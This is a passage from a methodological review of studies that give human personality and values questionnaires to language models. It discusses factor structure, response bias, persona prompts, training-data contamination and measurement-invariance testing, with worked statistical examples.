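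The result does not support such a strong conclusion, because the design would almost always produce it. Across independent runs, items correlate only through sampling noise. The similarity between random noise and a fixed list of 496 numbers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√496 = 0.045. Four of the six models were within two standard deviations of zero. The exceptions were Mistral 123B at 0.13 and Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.16, probably because the models could see their five previous answers. When Münker removed those answers, all six similarities fell to between −0.07 and 0.01.

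Münker also used exploratory graph analysis, which links items that remain correlated after accounting for the others and then looks for clusters in the resulting network. It recovered the four humour styles from the human answers. It found between two and eight clusters in the models' answers, and these did not match the styles. It could not run on the main data from either Llama model because some items had no variance. Unreliable items cannot explain the contrast, since the same 32 items gave four clear clusters in the human sample, although Altmann, who developed shorter versions of the questionnaire, reports that earlier research had found several of them unreliable in people.

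### Simulated people who are too uniform

Persona prompts avoid the problem of independent draws, but the resulting structure is often too simple. *Probable but Not Valid* found this even with the reverse-keyed items scored correctly. The average correlation between the 68 survey items was 0.36 in the median language model and 0.25 in the 100 people it imitated. The first eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the variance in the models and 33% in the people. Items from different scales moved together, so the simulated employees differed mainly in how positive they were about work in general.

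Studies that compare human and simulated loadings often use Tucker's congruence coefficient, which applies the cosine formula above to two columns of loadings. A common threshold for fair similarity is 0.85, which is easy to reach when all the loadings are positive. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model. The order is reversed, but the coefficient is still 1.64 / 1.74 = 0.94.

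Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items and recalculated the coefficient many times to see what values would arise by chance. On a work engagement questionnaire, the coefficients for 10 of their 37 models were no better than those for shuffled items. They recommend this check for any comparison of factor structures that involves language models.

### Differences among 244 models

Zierahn and colleagues treated each of 244 models from 49 families as one respondent, far more models than in the other studies that take this approach. They first assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning whether the items suit what they are supposed to measure. The original human items did not reach a sufficient level for language models, but items adapted for models could. The researchers then gave all the models the questionnaire with the best content validity.

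Only 3% of the total variance in scores came from differences between models. If the total variance were 1 on a 5-point scale, the standard deviation between models would be √0.03, or about 0.17 points. Differences this small make it hard to rank models reliably and are a poor basis for describing one as noticeably more agreeable than another.

Four of the five traits also correlated at 0.92 or more with each other, so the questionnaire measured almost the same thing with all four. If two trait scores each consist of a shared part and a separate part, a correlation of 0.92 means that the shared part has 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5 times the variance of the separate part. Across four such scores, a single component would account for about 94% of the variance.

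The shift towards socially desirable traits after instruction training may cause separate traits to merge in a factor analysis. Models that have had more of this training could score higher on all the desirable traits at once, and this could happen even if they paid close attention to what each item said. Response bias could also merge the traits if the questionnaire had many more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items. The answers to the reverse-keyed items would show which explanation is right.

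### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, values, anxiety and wellbeing. Each model answered every item in a separate request, without a persona. For each questionnaire, the researchers took the first factor or component and used its loadings to calculate one score per model. They then ran a PCA on the table of 50 models by 45 scores.

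The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest component would have explained about 8%. The models' scores on 32 of the questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value, including 0.93 for the HEXACO and 0.95 for an empathy questionnaire.

The 47.1% figure applies to the summary scores, not to the answers. Reducing each questionnaire to its largest dimension discards the other ways the models differ. In the HEXACO, for example, that dimension accounted for 28.9% of the variance in answers, and the shared component accounts for 86% (0.93²) of the variance in the HEXACO score. Through that dimension, the shared component therefore explains only about a quarter (0.289 × 0.86) of the variance in the HEXACO answers.

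Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have human experiences. In one of three tests of this idea, a semantic analysis of the items linked one end of the component to words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness and grief, and the other end to words about organisations and hospitality. The relationship was weak, explaining 7% of the differences between items.

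In the second test, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, and the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61% from its level under the neutral prompt. The models largely agreed on how a person would answer, though they differed when answering for themselves. A score built from the items with the largest drops in variance correlated at 0.86 with the component. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because both scores use the same answers to the neutral prompt.

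For the third test, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on properties such as how much the item concerned inner life and how well it would reflect on someone who endorsed it. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively. In a regression on all six properties, social desirability had a larger effect than inner life (−0.41 against 0.23). The regression explained 22.1% of the variance in how items related to the component.

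The direction of the response scales may have weakened these results. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to reward and punishment. One of them, "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", looks like a statement about inner experience and so should have correlated positively. But in the standard version of these scales, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". Plisiecki and colleagues kept the questionnaires' original instructions and correlated the raw numbers. If they also kept that order, the negative correlations mean that models that scored high on the component tended to agree with these items, as the experience hypothesis predicts.

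The component might also partly reflect a general tendency to agree. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models high on the component were less likely to say that they usually remain calm when things go badly. The 45 questionnaires included the BFI-2 and the HEXACO, and correlating models' acquiescence bias on these with their positions on the component would show how much the component overlaps with acquiescence.

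Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component arises because developers train models to be agreeable and also to avoid presenting themselves as human. They note that this explanation is hard to reconcile with the gaps between models from the same company, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at −7.54. Comparing one model at different stages of training would be a better test.

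Finding a factor does not show that a questionnaire's items measure anything. One of the 45 questionnaires, the Gavagai scale, asks about a meaningless concept, yet the models' answers to its eight items gave two factors. The first explained 27.9% of the variance, compared with 20.2% for the first factor of a 30-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, although a large share is easier to reach with fewer items.

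### People do not fit the model perfectly either

Human answers also fail the conventional cut-offs. The CFI was 0.71 for the five-trait model in Sühr and colleagues' human data and 0.75 for the HEXACO-60 in Peereboom and colleagues' sample. *Relaxing the confirmatory factor model in the Big Five* (Gray, 2025) describes the demands of CFA as often too restrictive.

Much of the misfit comes from the loadings that the researcher sets to zero. Replication Index's *what lurks beneath the big five* (2019) discusses an analysis by Robert McCrae and colleagues in which angry hostility, a part of neuroticism, had a loading of −0.40 on agreeableness. It makes sense that agreeable people are less often angry. If an agreeableness item has a loading of 0.7, the item and angry hostility will have a correlation of −0.40 × 0.7 = −0.28 through agreeableness. A confirmatory factor analysis that allows anger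 to load only on neuroticism cannot reproduce that correlation unless neuroticism and agreeableness correlate. With 60 items, many such omissions add up to a poor fit even if the five traits are real.

A fixed cut-off is therefore a poor way to decide whether a questionnaire works in language models. It is better to give people and language models the same questionnaire, fit the same factor model to equally large samples of their answers, and compare the results. Münker's comparison of human subsamples with each other is a useful example of a baseline. Allowing small secondary loadings in both groups would also improve the fit for answers that loosely follow the human pattern, but it would not turn a factor made of reverse-scored items into a personality trait, or separate four traits that correlate at 0.92.

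## What it means when the human structure does appear

Several studies have recovered the human structure, at least in part. Concluding from this that a model has extraversion or benevolence requires four more claims. The first is that the pattern comes from more than a few models that happen to differ. The second is that neither the wording of the items nor the model's memory of the questionnaire is enough to produce it. The third is that the trait varies in the model itself, not only in the personas it is prompted to play. The fourth is that the trait also shows in the model's behavior outside the questionnaire.

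### Personality scores from 1,250 profiles

The most thorough positive result comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who later published a peer-reviewed version as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO-300 and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), along with 11 scales for related things such as aggression and creativity. Each prompt contained one item, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. Each model answered 419 items for each of 1,250 persona-based profiles, for a total of 523,750 answers per model.

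The scores then had to pass four checks. Alpha and two other reliability coefficients had to reach 0.70. For convergent validity, a trait's scores on the two questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more. For discriminant validity, that correlation had to exceed the trait's correlations with the other four traits by at least 0.40 on average. For criterion validity, the trait had to relate to the outside scales at least as strongly as it does in people.

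| Model | Same-trait correlation between the two questionnaires | Margin over correlations with other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| PaLM 62B (base model) | 0.05 | −0.24 |

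Ten of the 18 models had a same-trait correlation of at least 0.60, and five had a margin of at least 0.40. All six base models had same-trait correlations close to zero.

The alphas in this study are more informative than usual because the IPIP-NEO-300 has enough reverse-keyed items to keep response bias from inflating them. Under personas, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o had alphas of at least 0.95 on all five scales, which means they agreed with statements and disagreed with their opposites.

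The evidence about factor structure is weaker. Serapio-García and colleagues considered conventional factor analysis inappropriate, partly because their profiles reused the same personas and so did not vary randomly as individuals do. They ran one anyway, as an exploration, on the 13 models whose answers were suitable. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the items loaded on the factor expected from human data. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45% did, although Mixtral had passed the correlation checks. Even for GPT-4o, the factor labelled extraversion correlated at only 0.41 with the ordinary extraversion score, so the two shared about 17% of their variance.

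The criterion check is also lenient, because any correlation above the human one passes. Persona samples tend to be more consistent than people, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found, and a stereotyped portrayal would pass easily.

### Four models, ten answers each

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times each, without personas. They told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each item matched the style its creators wanted. Taken literally, the answers are about the companies' intentions.

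They pooled the 40 answers and scored Schwartz's ten basic values, whose alphas ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. They then fitted a separate CFA to each value and reported acceptable fit and high loadings for nine of the ten.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' figures support a more modest conclusion. Their cut-offs were a CFI and TLI above 0.90 and a chi-square below five times the degrees of freedom, and only conformity, security, tradition and self-direction met all three. Power fell short on the TLI (0.845), universalism fell short on both indices, and the software found no solution for benevolence. Achievement, hedonism and stimulation have three items each, which give six variances and covariances. A one-factor model estimates six parameters, so no degrees of freedom remain and its fit cannot be tested. They left out the RMSEA because it depends on sample size. Their table implies values from 0.14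 to 0.26, far above the usual cut-off of 0.06, though the index is unreliable with only 40 answers.

The correlations between values only partly fit Schwartz's circle. Universalism and benevolence, which are neighbours on the circle, correlated at 0.45. But self-direction and stimulation correlated at −0.47, and security and conformity at −0.46, although both pairs are also neighbours.

The larger difficulty is that all 40 answers came from four models. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues looked for the weighted combination of values that best separated the models. On that combination, 92% of the variance lay between models and 8% between runs of the same model. The between-model share for any single value will be lower, because the combination was chosen to maximize it. Still, if most of the variance lies between models, a correlation across 40 answers is not much more reliable than one across four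 points. With four independent respondents and two unrelated, normally distributed traits, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so half of all unrelated pairs will correlate beyond ±0.5.

Differences between language models' average answers can also make a one-factor model fit. Suppose that four language models, each from a different company, average 2, 3, 4 and 5 on each of three items, and that each model's answers vary around its averages with a variance of 0.25, independently across items. The items are unrelated within every model, but across the pooled answers they correlate at 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.25) = 0.83. The averages could differ because of a trait, response bias, or anything else that distinguishes the four companies' products.

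A researcher could check whether the structure comes from differences between models by subtracting each model's average from its answers and repeating the analysis. Little structure would probably remain, since repeated runs of the same model differ mainly by sampling noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors in 25 models' answers to items written for language models. Replacing each model's runs with their average left the five factors almost unchanged, so the structure came from differences between the models.

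The other remedy is to add many more models. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models, and four of the Big Five traits merged. The human structure has not yet appeared in a comparably large sample of models that answer without personas.

### The circle of values depends on the prompt

Rozen and colleagues asked whether values correlate within one conversation as they do in people. They gave the PVQ-RR to six models 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For each set of answers, they drew a map that places highly correlated values close together. They then rotated and shifted the map to match the human one and summed the remaining squared distances, so a sum of 0 means the maps are identical.

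| Prompt | What it tells the model about the respondent | Distance from the human map across models and temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Generated persona | Two or three sentences that the model wrote itself | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | One thing the person cares about, such as protecting nature | 0.10–0.23 |

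If Rozen and colleagues also scaled the maps to the same size, as the usual method does, 19 points scattered at random would have an average distance from the human map of about 1 − 1.5/18 = 0.92. GPT-4's distances under the basic prompt were 0.92 and 0.88, so its map would be about as close to the human one as a random scatter. With the Value Anchor prompt, every model did far better than chance.

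The anchor phrases came from a different value questionnaire, and each mentioned a single value. The models gave that value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle high scores and the opposite values the lowest. Plotted around the circle, the scores roughly followed a sine wave.

This pattern is enough to produce the human map. Suppose that each persona's score for a value is the cosine of the angle between that value and the persona's favourite. If the personas' favourites are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between any two values is the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, while values on opposite sides of the circle correlate at about −1. The map therefore needs only a model that can work out how a person with one priority would rate everything else, and researchers who supply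 a persona for every position on the circle.

The prompt alone does not guarantee a circular structure. If the models had raised only the anchored value and left the other 18 unchanged, every pair of values would have correlated at −1/18 and no circle would have appeared. The models have evidently learned which values go together in people.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the method to seven models and the PVQ-40. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, and added a short description of that value. Their similarity score, 1 minus the distance between the maps, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, while ten randomly placed points would average about 0.17. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

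Yehudai and colleagues also varied the mix of personas. Research on people suggests that up to 53% have no dominant value, and the best mix represented them with answers the model gave without a value prompt. This mix averaged 0.83, against 0.79 when all ten value prompts had equal weight. They concluded that unprompted models are good stand-ins for people without a dominant value. But if the unprompted answers lie near the average of the others, adding them shrinks all the variances and covariances by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged. The mix's high score is therefore weak evidence for that conclusion.

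A researcher could attribute the circle to the model only if it appeared when no prompt described a person. Rozen and colleagues' basic prompt comes closest to this test, and its results were poor and unstable. Gemma 2 9B's distance was 0.42 at a temperature of 0 and 0.82 at 0.7. Rozen and colleagues concluded that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. Their evidence is limited, because repeated runs without personas could hardly produce a circle even if the model had stable values.

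On the IPIP-NEO-300 personality questionnaire, the human pattern appeared when one model played many people. When Meyer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to many models in their default state, response bias dominated instead.

### Items that read alike

People tend to give similar answers to items that mean similar things. According to *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026), this can create correlations between scales even if the constructs do not overlap. A language model's answers could show the expected grouping of items for the same reason.

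Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested how much of the human value structure can be recovered from the wording of the items alone, without respondents. They converted each PVQ-RR item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Shared phrasing makes all the embeddings look alike and hides the opposition between values, so they subtracted the questionnaire's average embedding from each one. The similarities between the 19 values then explained 55% of the variance in the human similarities, and the resulting map of the values resembled the one from people in 49 countries.

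A researcher can get a map close to the human one from the text of the questionnaire alone. Rozen et al. and Yehudai et al. compared their maps only with the human map. To show that the models' answers add anything, they would also need to build a map from the wording and check that the map from the answers is closer to the human one.

For personality questionnaires, reverse-keyed items give a sharper test of whether similar wording explains the human structure. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared embeddings of the 50 IPIP markers with the answers of 874,434 people. Wording alone gave a factor very close to human openness (congruence 0.92) but a poor match for agreeableness (0.52). Opposite items for the same trait, such as one about talking a lot and one about staying quiet, had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for items from different traits. Embeddings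 of this kind cannot show that two items are opposites. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o answered opposite items in opposite directions, so similar wording alone does not explain their results. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so it does not allow this check.

Another option is to use items that people group differently from what the wording suggests. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, plausibly because the symptoms occur together. A model that grouped them would be using more than the items' wording, although it could have learned from its training text that they occur together.

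### Questionnaires in the training data

Models have probably seen the published questionnaires and their scoring keys during training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured what 21 models knew about the BFI-44, the PVQ-40, a moral foundations questionnaire and a questionnaire on dark traits.

The models rarely reproduced items word for word, in some cases because they refused. When the researchers hid an item's key word, the models supplied it 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time. Nearly all the models could match items to the traits they measure, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.95. GPT-5 could also state how many points each answer option earns, with an average error of 0.02 points.

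In the last test, the researchers asked the models for an answer that would earn the lowest, middle or highest score on an item. A model that ignored the request and always chose the middle of a 5-point scale would miss by 1.33 points on average. GPT-5 missed by 0.11, and all 21 models missed by an average of 0.44.

These results show that many models could produce a chosen profile if asked, but not that they use this knowledge when they answer normally. Matching items to traits also does not require memory, because the items are easy to interpret. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), comparing embeddings of items with definitions of the constructs was enough to identify the right construct for 77% to 81% of the items in established questionnaires.

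To separate memory from a trait, a researcher would need to give the model new items whose purpose it cannot recognise and check whether the same structure appears. Such items seem possible to write. The same 2025 paper used a second set of items from outside the established questionnaires, and three Qwen models could hardly tell which of 15 constructs each one measured (average F1 between 0.06 and 0.11, close to guessing). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* comes close to this test because its researchers wrote their own items. None of their five factors correlated reliably with the Big Five scores of the same 25 models. This does not prove that memory caused the human structure elsewhere, because the new items may measure other things.

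Recognising a test may change a model's ordinary scores, though the evidence is indirect. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more socially desirable answers when it saw many items at once, which makes a personality test easier to recognise. That result concerns average scores and does not show whether recognition also changes which items vary together.

### Behaviour outside the questionnaire

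A trait should help predict what a model does in other situations. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave their four models two mental health dilemmas, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition. All 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction, in line with the models' general profile. But every model made the same choices, so the dilemmas could not show whether differences between the models' profiles affect their choices. GPT-3.5 always chose self-direction, although it was the only model that had not rated that value above the human median.

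Yehudai and colleagues compared the correlations between values and behaviour in value-prompted models with those in people. Agreement between the two sets of correlations averaged 0.78 for a charitable giving game and 0.39 for a helpfulness scale. Most of the behaviour measures were also questionnaires, given after the value prompt. The results show that a persona carries over from one task to another, but this doesn't establish how well they predict what the model does without a persona.

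Questionnaire scores can also look valid when behaviour does not follow them. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), researchers assigned nine levels of agreeableness to simulated members of a social network. One model's questionnaire scores matched the assigned order almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.96). But the scores for the lowest and highest levels were only 0.71 points apart on a 5-point scale, and the mix of personalities in the network had no effect on the model's behaviour.

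The evidence for models in their default state is discouraging so far. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports a gap between self-report and behaviour. The researchers also measured the same dimensions with two kinds of self-report, direct statements and short scenarios. The two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Simulating people and describing the model

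Some of these objections matter only if the researcher wants to describe the model itself. A researcher who uses a model in place of human respondents needs it to know how traits and values go together in people, and it doesn't matter that the model learned this by reading. Serapio-García and colleagues and the two value-prompting studies provide good evidence of this knowledge. The researchers mostly keep these two aims separate. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic", and Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about a model's internal psychology.

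Suppose instead that a company wants to know whether its chatbot is more agreeable than a competitor's. Both chatbots may portray 50 different people equally well, so high alphas and correlations under personas do not show which one is more agreeable. The company needs scores from the default state that stay consistent on reverse-keyed items and predict behaviour across many models. No study described above has produced scores that meet all three requirements.

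Memorizing the questionnaire can also harm simulation if a model repeats published findings instead of predicting a new sample's answers. Even a model that has learned how traits correlate on average may simulate unrealistic individuals. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared simulated respondents with matched people. A Qwen model came closest to the human distribution of Big Five answers in one dataset but had the highest contradiction rate in another, 0.24 compared with 0.08 for people. For several models, the average error in simulating an experiment was as large as the human effect.

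*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tests the simulation of individuals more directly, using a panel of 2,058 people who completed the same set of questionnaires. The researchers give a model one person's item-by-item answers to one questionnaire and ask it to complete a different one as that person. They can then compare each simulated answer with the person's real answer, which they could not do by comparing two average value maps.

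## Testing invariance between groups of respondents

A language model's answers can show the human factor structure and still give misleading averages, because individual items may have different loadings or intercepts in the model than in people. Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis (multi-group CFA) checks for this by holding more parameters equal across the groups at each step. The groups can be people and a model answering under personas, or two models.

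### The procedure, with an invented example

Suppose that 300 people answer nine value items, three each for benevolence, power and security, and that one language model answers the same items while playing 300 personas. The analyst then tests invariance in four steps.

1. Fit the factor model to each group separately. If it fits badly in either group, stop, because later steps only add constraints.
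2. Fit both groups at once with the same structure and let everything else differ. Each group has 45 variances and covariances and 21 parameters (nine loadings, nine noise variances and three correlations between factors), so the two groups together have 48 degrees of freedom.
3. Hold the nine loadings equal. The software can now estimate how much the three traits vary in one group relative to the other, which uses up three of the nine constraints, so the degrees of freedom rise by six.
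4. Hold the nine intercepts equal as well. The software can now estimate how far apart the groups are on each of the three traits, and the degrees of freedom again rise by six. These three estimates are the differences that the researcher wanted to know.

In this invented example, the baseline model in which no items are related has an excess misfit of 1,200.

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI (change) | RMSEA (change) |
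|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 108 | 48 | 0.950 | 0.065 |
| Equal loadings | 120 | 54 | 0.945 (−0.005) | 0.064 (−0.001) |
| Equal intercepts | 180 | 60 | 0.900 (−0.045) | 0.082 (+0.018) |

Analysts usually accept a step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. Here equal loadings meet these limits, but equal intercepts do not. The researcher can therefore compare how strongly benevolence and power are related in the two groups, but cannot report that the model is more benevolent than people.

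A chi-square test of the same steps depends heavily on the number of respondents. At the equal-loadings step, chi-square rises by 12 on 6 degrees of freedom, which is not quite significant (p = .06). With ten times as many respondents and the same pattern of answers, the rise would be about 66 and highly significant, while the CFI would stay the same. Significance is not very informative here because a researcher can generate as many model answers as the budget allows.

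For ordered answer options, thresholds take the place of intercepts. If none of a language model's personas answers 1, for example, the software cannot estimate the threshold between 1 and 2 for that group. The analyst then has to merge options in both groups, which also discards information about the human respondents.

### Where the limits come from

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) applied these limits to simulated survey respondents and attributed them to Chen (2007). Chen simulated two groups whose items differed by known amounts and recorded how much the fit indices changed. The limits of 0.010 and 0.015 apply to groups of similar size with more than 300 respondents in total. For smaller and unequal groups, Chen proposed 0.005 and 0.010. Because Chen's simulated groups shared a factor structure, the limits are of little use when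 the same-structure model already fits badly.

Unequal group sizes can hide a real difference between the groups. The misfit from forcing parameters to be equal across two groups depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, while the baseline misfit in the CFI grows with the total sample. If a researcher compared 100 runs of a model with a million people, forcing the loadings to be equal would barely change the CFI, even if they were very different. Drawing a random sample of people as large as the model's sample avoids this.

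*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of ways to encourage people to save water and energy, sets stricter limits, allowing changes of at most 0.01 in the CFI, the RMSEA and the SRMR, which measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. It also compares the equal-intercepts model with the same-structure model instead of the equal-loadings model, so the limits apply to the combined loss of fit from equating loadings and intercepts.

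### Why few studies reach the test

Sühr and colleagues describe the multi-group procedure, and Peereboom and colleagues call it the preferred way to compare factor structures. Both studies stopped at step 1, without running the procedure, because no model's answers fitted any version of the human factor model.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* lists agree bias, the missing block structure and the poor fit found by Sühr and colleagues as three failures of measurement invariance. Lin is more careful and treats a collapsed factor structure as a strong sign that even configural invariance may fail, but not as a formal test of it. The distinction matters because a factor model can also fail when the sample is too small or the runs hardly differ from each other.

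Peereboom and colleagues' human sample also missed the usual cut-offs, so a strict analyst would have stopped at step 1 even if the models had fitted perfectly. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that good fit and invariance are hard to reach even between human populations, and that using them to judge a model's ability to simulate personality is "both trivial and irrelevant".

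This is a reasonable objection to treating a failed test as proof that a model simulates people badly. But a researcher who wants to compare average scores still needs invariance, whether the groups are two human cultures or a model and people.

Comparing two families of models is also difficult because each family has few models. Even Zierahn and colleagues' large sample averaged only five per family, far too few for a factor analysis within each family. A researcher would have to pick one model from each family and use personas as respondents. Giving both models the same 300 personas creates matched pairs, but standard multi-group CFA assumes that the groups are independent. Randomly assigning half of the personas to each model solves this.

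### Four studies that ran the full sequence

Cipriani and colleagues did complete the invariance test, in four preregistered studies that compared people in the UK with GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt told the model to impersonate a person of a given age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity, and to answer the whole questionnaire in one reply. The researchers used three wordings of the prompt and averaged the three answers to each item.

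None of the questionnaires measures values or the Big Five. Study 1 used a scale about noticing climate change, and Study 2 used one about confidence with information technology. For Studies 3 and 4, the researchers wrote new scales on shame and guilt about using AI and on anxiety about AI. They chose the final items by running exploratory factor analyses on the simulated answers before they recruited people. The table gives the CFI and RMSEA at each step.

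| Study | Items | People / simulated | Same structure | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climate perception | 15 | 316 / 322 | 0.894 / 0.099 | 0.853 / 0.113 | 0.762 / 0.139 |
| 2. Technology self-concept | 25 | 331 / 331 | 0.953 / 0.084 | 0.937 / 0.096 | 0.906 / 0.115 |
| 3. Shame and guilt about AI | 9 | 301 / 300 | 0.980 / 0.063 | 0.972 / 0.070 | 0.961 / 0.079 |
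| 4. Anxiety about AI | 13 | 301 / 300 | 0.962 / 0.078 | 0.956 / 0.082 | 0.949 / 0.086 |

Study 1 failed at the first joint model. The simulated answers alone had a CFI of 0.827, but the joint CFI was 0.894 because the human answers fitted better and raised it, which shows why step 1 comes first. Study 2 reached configural invariance. At the equal-loadings step, its CFI fell by 0.016, which is too much, while its RMSEA rose by an acceptable 0.012.

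The researchers reported that Studies 3 and 4 reached scalar invariance. Study 4 clearly met the limits they had chosen. In Study 3, the CFI fell by 0.011 at the last step, just over the limit, which they called approximate invariance. Both studies would fail the stricter rule from the nudging study, since the CFI fell by 0.019 and 0.013 between the same-structure and equal-intercepts models.

Cipriani and colleagues suggest that scales developed on simulated answers may generalise better to people than the reverse, because the model interprets the items in a more standard way. A simpler explanation is that they kept the items that formed clean factors in the simulated answers and then compared those same answers with people's, which inflates the simulated group's fit. The new scales are also shorter than the other two.

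Still, the human half of the result is impressive. The human answers were collected in 2025, after the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorised the structure of these particular scales. But similar wording could account for much of the result.

The assumption of equal noise variances failed in all four studies. The CFI fell to 0.390 in Study 4, and in Study 3 the software returned an impossible solution. Averaging the three answers makes this failure likely. If their noise is independent, averaging cuts its variance to a third, so a model exactly as noisy as a person would still fail. Averaging also lets a simulated person score 3.67 on an item, an answer no real participant can give.

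The four studies also show that comparing averages is not enough to judge invariance. In Study 1 the factor model failed, yet the average simulated and human scores did not differ significantly on any subscale. In Studies 3 and 4, which came closest to scalar invariance, the simulated respondents differed significantly from people on shame, guilt and four of the five anxieties. If the intercepts really are equal, these are differences in the traits that the personas portray.

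Cipriani and colleagues also compared simulated men with simulated women and reported "full internal measurement invariance across gender". The results of Studies 3 and 4 support this. In Study 2, however, constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI from 0.953 to 0.932, twice the allowed change. In Study 1, the CFI fell to 0.640.

Passing this test can also be uninformative. If a model ignores the gender in its prompt, the simulated men and women are two random samples from the same population, so their estimated parameters differ only by chance. This is realistic, since Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that changing only a persona's gender moved answers by just 0.06 human standard deviations.

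The researchers warn that apparent variation between individuals may be sampling noise, because every simulated respondent came from one model. This warning applies to all such tests. No published study appears to have run the full sequence of invariance tests on a Big Five or values questionnaire given to a language model, or to have compared two model families this way.

### Comparing loadings directly

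When the full test is impossible, a researcher can still estimate the loadings in each group and compare them. Sühr and colleagues do this in their 2026 position paper for a BFI-2 item meant to measure open-mindedness, which describes someone as inventive and good at finding clever ways to do things. The human loadings come from a sample of 470 people, and the GPT-4 loadings come from 100 runs without personas at a temperature of 1.

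| Component | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and 6% of the variance in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure the personality of a language model.

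GPT-4's loadings may not reflect any trait. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because the answers never varied. If the other 42 were unrelated, the first five components of a table with 100 rows would still have eigenvalues of roughly 2 to 2.6 by chance, and a typical loading on them would be about √(2.2 / 42) = 0.23. The loading of 0.25 is therefore about what random answers would produce. This is a further reason not to score such runs for open-mindedness, but it is less informative about whether the item would work among respondents who really differ.

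Standardised loadings like these also depend on how much the trait varies in the group. Suppose an item has an unstandardised loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1 in both groups. If the trait variance is 1 in people, the standardised loading is √(1/2) = 0.71. If the trait variance is only 0.1 across a model's runs, it is √(0.1/1.1) = 0.30. A smaller standardised loading therefore does not by itself show that metric invariance fails. Multi-group CFA avoids this error because it compares unstandardised loadings and lets the trait variances differ.

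Tucker's congruence coefficient compares a whole column of loadings in one number, but it ignores their overall size. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in people and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.35 in a model give a perfect coefficient of 1, although every item responds half as strongly in the model. A coefficient no higher than those for shuffled items is good evidence against a shared structure, but a high coefficient supports configural invariance at most. Neither method uses intercepts, so neither can justify comparing averages.

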